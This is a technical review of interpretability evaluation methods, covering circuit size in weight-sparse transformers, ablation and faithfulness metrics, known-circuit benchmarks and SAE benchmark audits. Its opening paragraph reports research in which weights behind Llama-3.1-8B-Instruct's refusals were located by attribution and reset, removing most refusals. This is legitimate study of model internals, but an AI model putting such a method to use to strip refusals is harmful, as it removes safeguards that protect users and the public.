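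Arora and colleagues ran such a check in a different setting. They used MAttr to find which weight changes made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, training it on a judge's ratings of the model's answers. They then reset the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before instruction training, which removed most refusals, both on held-out requests and on a separate benchmark. Resetting the top 1% chosen by another attribution method, trained on the same loss, also removed most refusals. The two methods differed more on a test of instruction following, which was not part of the objective. The original model scored 74.7%, the model reset using MAttr scored 71.7%, and the model reset using the other method scored 47.5%.

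## The dispute over circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

Circuit size is easy to optimise because a pruning algorithm can penalise it directly. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used it as their main measure of interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They reported that transformers trained with most of their weights at zero perform simple tasks with much smaller circuits than ordinary, "dense" transformers. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated most of this result but found that nearly the same pruning method could produce a small circuit for a nonsense task.

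### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages spreading one concept over many units. These models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability.

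The units are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel of a head, or one dimension that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each of the 20 tasks has two possible completions, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

To find a circuit, the researchers use learned masks, with an on/off switch for every node and mean ablation over the pretraining data for the nodes that are off. Training minimises

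task loss + λ × (number of nodes that are on)

where λ sets the penalty on size. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. After training, a search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually a cross-entropy of 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. The interpretability score is the number of edges in the circuit, combined across tasks as a geometric mean.

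The procedure allows more adjustment than this description suggests. The researchers tuned the pruning settings over 256 runs for every pair of a model and a task, which improved the circuits dramatically. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's logits before measuring the loss. Suppose a circuit gives the right completion a logit lead of just 0.2 on every prompt. If only the two candidate completions are counted, the right one has a probability of 55% and the loss is 0.60, which misses the target. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets it. A circuit can therefore reach the target with a tiny signal, as long as it separates the two answers consistently. The researchers say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

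### Sixteen times smaller

The main comparison was between a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

Part of this ratio could arise because a sparse model has fewer edges between the same number of nodes. If 20 nodes feed another 20 in a dense model, they have 400 edges between them. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero, and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the same 40 nodes have about four edges, even though the task needs just as many nodes. The sparse models are also wider, which could raise the count, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell how much of it reflects a simpler mechanism.

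Gao and colleagues also had evidence besides circuit size. Ablating each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. They also spent about a day on each of three circuits, removing leftover nodes by hand and using activation patching to test their descriptions of the remaining nodes. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer detects quotation marks and their type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's four central components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, which is a sign of isolation that does not depend on the task loss.

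The researchers' best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket where it needs two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error. These predictions concerned the full model on inputs outside the pruning data, and a circuit that worked only in isolation would have been unlikely to get them right. But the researchers chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, so this success is weak evidence about the average circuit behind the 16-fold figure.

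They also argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look too good, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches for the removals that give the lowest loss, so it will tend to find the cases where unusual activations help.

### The replication

Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories. The fraction of nonzero weights in the sparse models ranged from 1 in 64 to 1 in 500. Three tasks tested them:

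- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- a simplified IOI task, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her"
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the sparse models' advantage isn't just due to having fewer weights to count. However, the replication doesn't confirm the 16-fold ratio, and the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

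Drori made one important change to the method, using zero ablation instead of mean ablation for the remaining experiments. Zero ablation gave much smaller circuits in almost every comparison, which was an improvement judged by circuit size alone.

### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the training data would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. For the real pronoun task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

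Pruning doesn't change any weights, but choosing which nodes to keep is also a form of training. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them, so many that some will turn a signal for the name's gender into a preference between almost any two words.

The nonsense task provides a null baseline for circuit size. A 30-node circuit for the real task would have been poor evidence of a pronoun mechanism, because pruning can produce a circuit that small without one. The ten-node circuit is better evidence, but it is smaller only by a factor of three. The tasks are also not perfectly matched, because "he" and "she" are natural continuations, while the nonsense circuit has to promote two words that make no sense there, which may take extra nodes. A closer control would keep the pronouns but swap them, so that "she" is correct after "leo".

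This test used zero ablation, so it doesn't show how easily Gao and colleagues' procedure would solve a nonsense task. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 nodes.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

A circuit for a real task can also give the right answers without computing them the way the full model does. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every attention score is the same and the head attends equally to all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the head copies little besides the name. The circuit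 correctly identifies the name as the source of the gender information, but it omits the step by which the full model selects the name.

A necessity test might not reveal this omission. If the full model also needs those value nodes, ablating them will impair the model, and the circuit will look both necessary and sufficient even though it omits the attention step.

Individual nodes can change their roles as well. Drori gives three examples:

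| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | Node's activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI | Depends on the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

Ablating the nodes that feed into a node changes what that node computes. A researcher who interprets the circuit from activations recorded after pruning may therefore describe a mechanism that exists only in the pruned circuit. Recording the same nodes in the full model takes one more forward pass and would have revealed all three changes.

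The last experiment tested whether circuits generalise like the model they came from. The IOI prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun that matches the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts, so it was mainly using the first name.

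Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. Others behaved quite differently, even though every run used the same settings.

Drori concludes that the failing circuits do not represent what the model does, but they may have isolated a weak pathway that the model does use. If the model relied mainly on the first name and slightly on the second, the two signals would agree on mixed-gender prompts and conflict on same-gender ones, which fits the drop from 0.89 to 0.81. Ablating a failing circuit in the full model would test this, because the probability of the right pronoun on same-gender prompts should rise if this explanation is right. Even then, a circuit that represents only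 the minor pathway would misrepresent how the model does the task.

### How layer normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Drori found that the stream is smaller after pruning, so the final normalisation amplifies what is left.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the normalisation divides by 20. The signal is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps one of the ten adds only 1, but if the residual stream shrinks enough to make the divisor 2, the signal is again 0.5. The loss would be the same even though the circuit has lost 90% of what the full model adds towards the right answer.

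To prevent this amplification, Drori saved the divisors from the full model and used them in the circuit. In the example, the signal would fall to 1/20 = 0.05. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss, so some of the small circuits had depended on amplification.

Freezing normalisation did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. IOI circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of the two sparse models tested but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the smaller one. Each set of 100 runs used the best settings from a single tuning search, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference between the models. Drori still considers freezing normalisation right in principle, but not a complete solution.

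### What the results count against

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm. The experiments provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a promising approach, since a model can contain clear circuits that a particular search fails to extract.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights without using pruned circuits. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and the pipeline tests that account on held-out text. The accounts passed for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. This gives some support to the claim that single weights are easier to understand in sparse models, but not to the claim about circuit size.

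Drori concludes that researchers should not aim only for smaller circuits at a lower loss. For example, switching to zero ablation improved that trade-off but may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then testing again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

Finding such a measure is difficult. One attempt ranked nodes by how much ablating each one alone raised the loss, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, much like a constant. A circuit might therefore score poorly for leaving out nodes that do nothing specific to the task.

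### Choosing the ablation against the circuit

One commenter on Drori's post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits than zero ablation in their own experiments. Neither kind of ablation is therefore always more lenient.

Another commenter had seen similar failures in work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts. In a large network, a search can choose what to ablate so that the side effects cancel out and leave the desired output. The commenter's remedy is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Instead, the test ablates random subsets of the outside nodes, or subsets that an optimiser (the adversary) has chosen to do the most damage. For a circuit C, the adversarial version replaces

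loss(all nodes outside C ablated)

with

max over S of loss(S ablated), where S is any set of nodes outside C

A faithful circuit should keep the loss low for every S, including the empty set, for which the test runs the full model. A nonsense circuit fails in that case because the full model cannot do the nonsense task. The commenter adds that this approach removes the need to freeze the normalisation.

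An adversary that can choose a different S for each input may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one S for a whole batch. Adversarial tests can also make circuits larger by adding nodes that do nothing for the task. In the earlier example by Niels and Iván, node A does the task alone and two constant nodes cancel out. Under zero ablation, an adversary could ruin the output by removing only one of the constant nodes, so the circuit would need all three nodes to pass. Testing random subsets is milder because it measures average damage instead of the worst case.

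### The lottery ticket argument

One reason Drori gave for concern was earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. A commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task by themselves. The commenter compared the search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. Finding one would not prove that we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape.

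The reply was that the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that researchers then train. In the work Drori cited, the weights stayed random and the performance came entirely from the mask. The commenter accepted the correction.

The distinction matters because a subnetwork that works immediately could be mistaken for a circuit, while one that still needs training is only a good starting point. If pruning can find a working subnetwork in random weights, finding one in a trained model is weak evidence that training produced it. The screw analogy still helps show why the amount of searching matters. A screw among the first ten pieces of metal would suggest that someone made it, but one among billions might be an accident. Checking a circuit therefore requires running the same search on a model with random weights and comparing the sizes.

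### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Zhang (2026) took these problems into account in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of vision transformers. The models had dense weights when they learned to classify images. Zhang then removed 70% or 90% of the weights and, in most comparisons, retrained the rest to recover accuracy. In this study, a circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as "American alligator".

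The search uses learned masks and mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues did, with three changes:

- The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.
- Each layer normalisation divides by at least as much as in the full model, so it cannot amplify a weak signal.
- Circuits from different models are trimmed to the same fidelity before the comparison. Fidelity is Cohen's κ, the agreement between circuit and model beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect).

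The main results, averaged over 100 classes for models retrained on labels, were:

| Model | Circuit size, share of nodes | Circuit's share of remaining weights | Fidelity before trimming, with the limit on normalisation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% removed | 15.8% | 24.2% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 90% removed | 15.8% | 24.9% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. But a model with a tenth of its weights left will have roughly a tenth as many in almost any group of nodes. The circuits were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights, and they had slightly more nodes. The last two columns show that without the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost far more fidelity than those of the 90% model, which would make the pruned model look simpler.

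The pruned models' weights split more cleanly into groups, but their individual neurons, SAE features and maps of important pixels were not generally more interpretable. Retraining a dense model without removing any weights changed most of these measures at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights did.

Zhang also tested the circuits by removing 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring only those inside a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' log-probabilities, while restoring equally many weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators had dropped from 92% to 48%, and restoring the original circuit returned it to 92%. Restoring weights is a different intervention from the ablation that found the circuits, so this is good evidence that learned masks can locate parts of the model that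 a class depends on.

These results do not refute the claim about weight-sparse training. Zhang's models learned their computations with dense weights and lost most of those weights afterwards, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had to learn with few weights. Zhang suggests that only learning with few weights lets a model organise its computation around sparsity. The study does show, however, that a lower weight count does not necessarily mean a simpler decision.

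### Small circuits with most of the behaviour outside

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use sparse activations with dense weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can fire at each token. Gao distinguishes activation sparsity from weight sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and says the advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee units have few interactions.

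The weight-sparse model's neurons are easier to describe than those of a dense model. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% of the time for a dense model with the same loss.

For circuits, Korznikov and colleagues report faithfulness and completeness together. Each is the predicted word's probability after the ablation (of every neuron outside the circuit, or of the circuit itself), divided by its probability in the full model. For 15 of 16 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. Four of these circuits show how much completeness varied:

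| Predicted word | Neurons | Faithfulness | Completeness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| read | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The "mirror" circuit is the smallest of the four, but ranking by size alone would wrongly make "mirror" seem more localised than "table". Removing the three "mirror" neurons leaves 91% of the probability in place, which suggests that other neurons can support the same word. A 20-neuron circuit for "mirror" still had a completeness of 0.63. The larger "table" circuit is much better evidence of localisation, because the prediction almost disappears without it.

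The search has some of the freedom Drori warned about. It adds neurons according to their effect on the probability of one word after one prompt, and the faithfulness score uses the same probability and zero ablation. One could easily add a nonsense control by searching for an equally small circuit that predicts an unrelated word.

Korznikov and colleagues also use the model to test methods that learn features, with its own neurons as the standard. They trained an SAE on one MLP layer's outputs and trained a transcoder, which is a similar network, to predict those outputs from the layer's inputs. Cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest learned one averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The circuits have no such standard, because even if we know every neuron, we still don't know which ones the model needs to predict "mirror".

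## Testing metrics on models whose circuits and features are known

A researcher can obtain a standard for circuits by choosing an algorithm and building a transformer that carries it out. The correct circuit is then known before anyone searches for it, so the researcher can check whether a metric gives it a good score.

### From a program to a trained model

Tracr derives a transformer's weights from a program, so the researcher knows which component holds each variable. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, illustrate this with the task from Miller and colleagues' Tracr example, which is to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each token with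 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. For the input "x a x", the marks are 1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.67.

Tracr's weights look little like those of an ordinary trained model. InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, therefore adds a training stage called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It assigns each variable of the program to a component of a new transformer, then trains that transformer to meet two requirements:

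- Replacing an assigned component's output with its value on another prompt should change the model's answer exactly as swapping the variable would change the program's answer.
- Replacing the output of any component outside the circuit should change nothing.

Suppose the input is "x a x" and the MLP layer's output comes from a run on "a a a". All the marks are now 0, so the model should answer 0 at every position, although the input still contains "x". The second, "strict" requirement discourages the model from solving the task somewhere else. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers.

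The procedure can fail. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more compiled programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed their reconstruction check.

### Counting wrong edges

With a known circuit, every edge that a method returns is either correct or spurious, and every edge of the reference circuit is either found or missed:

precision = correct / (correct + spurious)

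recall = correct / (correct + missed)

structural Hamming distance (SHD) = spurious + missed

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges one must add or remove to turn the proposed circuit into the reference. In one InterpBench model with eight reference edges, EAP-IG found two of them and included five edges that were not in the reference. Its precision was 2/7 = 0.29 and its recall was 2/8 = 0.25. Its SHD was 11, for the five wrong edges and the six missing ones.

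These scores don't involve ablation, so they can also be used to grade methods that never intervene on the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, CircuitLasso, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and keeps the connections with nonzero coefficients as edges. The table gives averages over 16 InterpBench models. The last row, which is not from the paper, is a null baseline that returns no edges.

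| Method | Spurious edges | Missed edges | SHD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 | undefined | 0 |

Most of the errors are missed edges: 81% for CircuitLasso, 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso matches EAP-IG's accuracy in about a third of the time, and the two do have similar SHDs. However, the reference circuits have only two to eight edges each, so an SHD of 2 or 3 can mean that a method missed the whole circuit. EAP is barely better than returning no edges (last row).

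CircuitLasso's reported average precision depends on how undefined values are scored. In three models, the error counts imply that CircuitLasso returned no edges, which makes its precision 0/0. Yin and colleagues record this as 0. Leaving out those three models raises CircuitLasso's average from 0.71 to 0.87, slightly above EAP-IG's 0.85.

All three scores also need a cut-off to turn a ranking into a circuit. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using the edge AUROC, which measures how often a correct edge outranks a wrong one. Mueller and colleagues use the same measure in their check on a known IOI circuit. Tan and colleagues' method, a neural network trained on the known circuits of other models, had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out models. When few edges are correct, the AUROC can be high even if the circuit is poor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit and a method ranks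 50 wrong edges above all of them. The AUROC is 940/990 = 0.95, but the top ten edges are all wrong.

Another problem with training on known circuits is that the network may have learned regularities that come from SIIT, which produced both its training and test models. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models of this kind.

### Choosing between circuits of equal size

These comparisons evaluate methods for finding circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use known and previously studied circuits to evaluate faithfulness itself. They test whether, of two circuits of the same size, the one that reproduces the model's behaviour better also gets the higher score.

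The evaluation used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinarily trained models. The four tasks are IOI, the Python documentation task, the year-range task (called Greater-Than), and a task in which GPT-2 small completes an acronym. The reference circuits for these four tasks come from earlier human analysis.

In the first experiment, the researchers edited each reference circuit without using a search method. They removed k components at random and added k others, so the size stayed the same. The edits ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. The researchers kept every version, however badly it performed.

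Each circuit then received two scores, F and Q. F, or faithfulness, was the negative KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. Q was the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, even when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, Q was instead the share of answers with a valid end year. F used resampling, mean or zero ablation, while Q always used resampling, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt.

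A pair of circuits, B (better) and W (worse), counts as misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Ties count as correct here because they stay in the denominator, so a score that ordered circuits at random would misrank at most 50% of pairs.

On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. But when the researchers compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked only 3.9% of pairs under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

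The second experiment used circuits that four search methods had found. Each method ran 30 times per task with different random seeds, and the researchers cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. Edge-SP is a method that learns masks over edges. For the four tasks in ordinarily trained models, the results were:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss in Q, resampling |
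|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column is the average gap in Q between the two circuits of a misranked pair. Under resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs were in the wrong order, but the gap was usually small. EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because its circuits have such similar Q scores. On Greater-Than, for example, they averaged 99.7%.

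Replacing the KL divergence did not solve the problem. Under resampling, the pooled rate for the four methods was 18.0% with the KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities. Across all three kinds of ablation, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these the loss in Q was at least five points. Agreement between faithfulness measures is therefore only weak evidence that their ranking is correct when they all come from the same ablated runs.

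### How far Q can be trusted

These rates are reliable only if Q is, and there is some evidence that it is. The InterpBench reference circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%, and the published IOI circuit scored 99%. Replacing 5% of the IOI circuit's edges lowered the average score to 95%, and replacing 75% lowered it to 48%, so Q responds to known damage. However, the published Python documentation circuit scored only 34%.

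But Q is also the result of an ablation. Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion", in which ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, and the new inputs impair some circuits more than others. Resampling distorts the context for Q in the same way as for F, so a misranking under resampling must come from another difference between the two scores, such as the prompts or the method of comparing outputs.

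The comparison of outputs can produce a misranking without any distortion. Suppose the full model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40:

| Circuit | Probabilities | Same answer as the model? | KL divergence (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.95, 0.05 | Yes | 0.56 |
| W | 0.48, 0.52 | No | 0.03 |

B scores better on Q, and W scores far better on F. F isn't obviously wrong, because W's probabilities are much closer to the model's. The two scores measure different things, so the choice between them depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's answers or its whole output.

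Small samples also matter. For a task with one answer per prompt, Q is calculated from 300 answers, so each answer is worth 0.33 points. Among the edited circuits for the four tasks, the median loss in a resampling misranking was 1.0 point, or three answers, so many of these pairs could change order with another 100 prompts. Small samples cannot explain all the misrankings, since 333 of the 2,879 had losses of at least five points.

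The jump to 53.4% under zero ablation is too large to be noise, but it shows only that the two ablations disagree. If Q had used zero ablation, the resampling scores might have looked faulty instead. Miller and colleagues showed that neither ablation is correct for every claim about a circuit.

In one InterpBench model, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a Q 61 points lower on average. Because the circuit is known, there is a reason independent of these scores to prefer it to the edited version. But SIIT trains these models on values swapped between prompts, so the circuit was not trained to handle zeros. The result is good evidence against using zero ablation on InterpBench and weaker evidence against using it elsewhere.

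The edited InterpBench circuits also allow a test without Q. Each one is the known circuit with exactly k edges removed and k others added, an SHD of 2k. Checking whether faithfulness falls as k rises would compare the metric with a known number of edge changes rather than with a second ablation score.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results. For each pair, they restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model, for both circuits, and recomputed faithfulness. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs of a single component, was enough.

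The researchers included only pairs with a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points and a misranking on both sets of prompts. These are sensible ways to exclude noise, but the pairs are not a random sample, so 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general.

A bigger weakness is that the search tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair, ten at each of five levels, and a single reversal counted as success. If restoring connections merely shuffled the order of two similar circuits at random, ten attempts would include at least one reversal 99.9% of the time. The held-out prompts don't rule this out, because a restoration that happens to favour circuit B on one set of IOI prompts will usually favour it on another set too. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would be the missing control. If it reversed most of those as well, the 96 reversals would show that the order of similar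 circuits is easily changed, but not that restoring the context corrects it.

Geng and colleagues claim only that context distortion contributes to misranking, and they present the restoration as a diagnostic. They also point out that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute by itself.

### Synthetic features

A similar approach works for features, without a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activation vectors from features that they define themselves:

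a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and b is a constant vector. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are active much more often than others. Of the features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

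The researcher trains an SAE on these vectors without giving it the true directions, then compares the directions it learns with the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different true one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines the detector's precision and recall. An SAE can get a moderate MCC without separating the features. If every latent were an equal blend of two perpendicular features, the MCC would be 0.71.

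The benchmark shows that an SAE can rebuild its input well without recovering the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction of the five types tested but did poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their MCC and F1 fell. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents are trained to rebuild the input on their own, recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Reconstruction is part of the training objective, so this is another case of a method doing well on what it optimises without finding the right units.

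### An audit of SAE benchmarks

For a real language model, nobody can compute an MCC, so researchers rely on indirect scores. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them from SAEBench, the standard collection:

- Sparse probing (classification from only a few latents) uses 5 datasets, and a variant called sae-probes uses 113.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and subtracts the damage to classifiers for other categories. It resembles the net score for circuits.
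- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. It ablates the N latents most associated with the cue and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Automated interpretation tests whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

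Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, but not of the other two metrics, which need real text or a real language model. The test SAEs included 35 trained ones of five types, three deliberately degraded ones, and a "perfect oracle" whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features. A good score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does. Rare features that the SAEs have no room to represent serve as a negative control, and for these the score should not match that ranking.

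The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 ablated latents for TPP and SCR.

| Score | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probing, single rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
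| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the ground truth reasonably well, but it could not distinguish between the better SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP failed at its usual setting of 10 latents, where its correlation with MCC was close to zero. At every setting, TPP tracked MCC more closely on the control features than on the features the SAEs could represent.

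At its usual setting, also 10 latents, SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65, which looks acceptable, but it made a serious error at the top of the scale by scoring the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse, possibly because a good SAE stores the cue in very few latents, so most of the 500 that SCR removes carry something else.

Tests on a real model support part of this conclusion. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents fell during training, as if training had made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

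Chanin also degraded a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version kept the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, but shuffled the output vectors among the latents. The other had random weights and about as many active latents as the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled outputs | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
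| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not change the first three scores, because they use only the encoder. An SAE could do well on them even if ablating or steering with its latents had the wrong effects. RAVEL and SCR fell sharply for both degraded versions. SCR can therefore detect severe damage, even though it is unreliable for ranking intact SAEs. Chanin says the same of TPP, but the evidence is weaker because the original SAE's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is large compared with a drop of 0.042.

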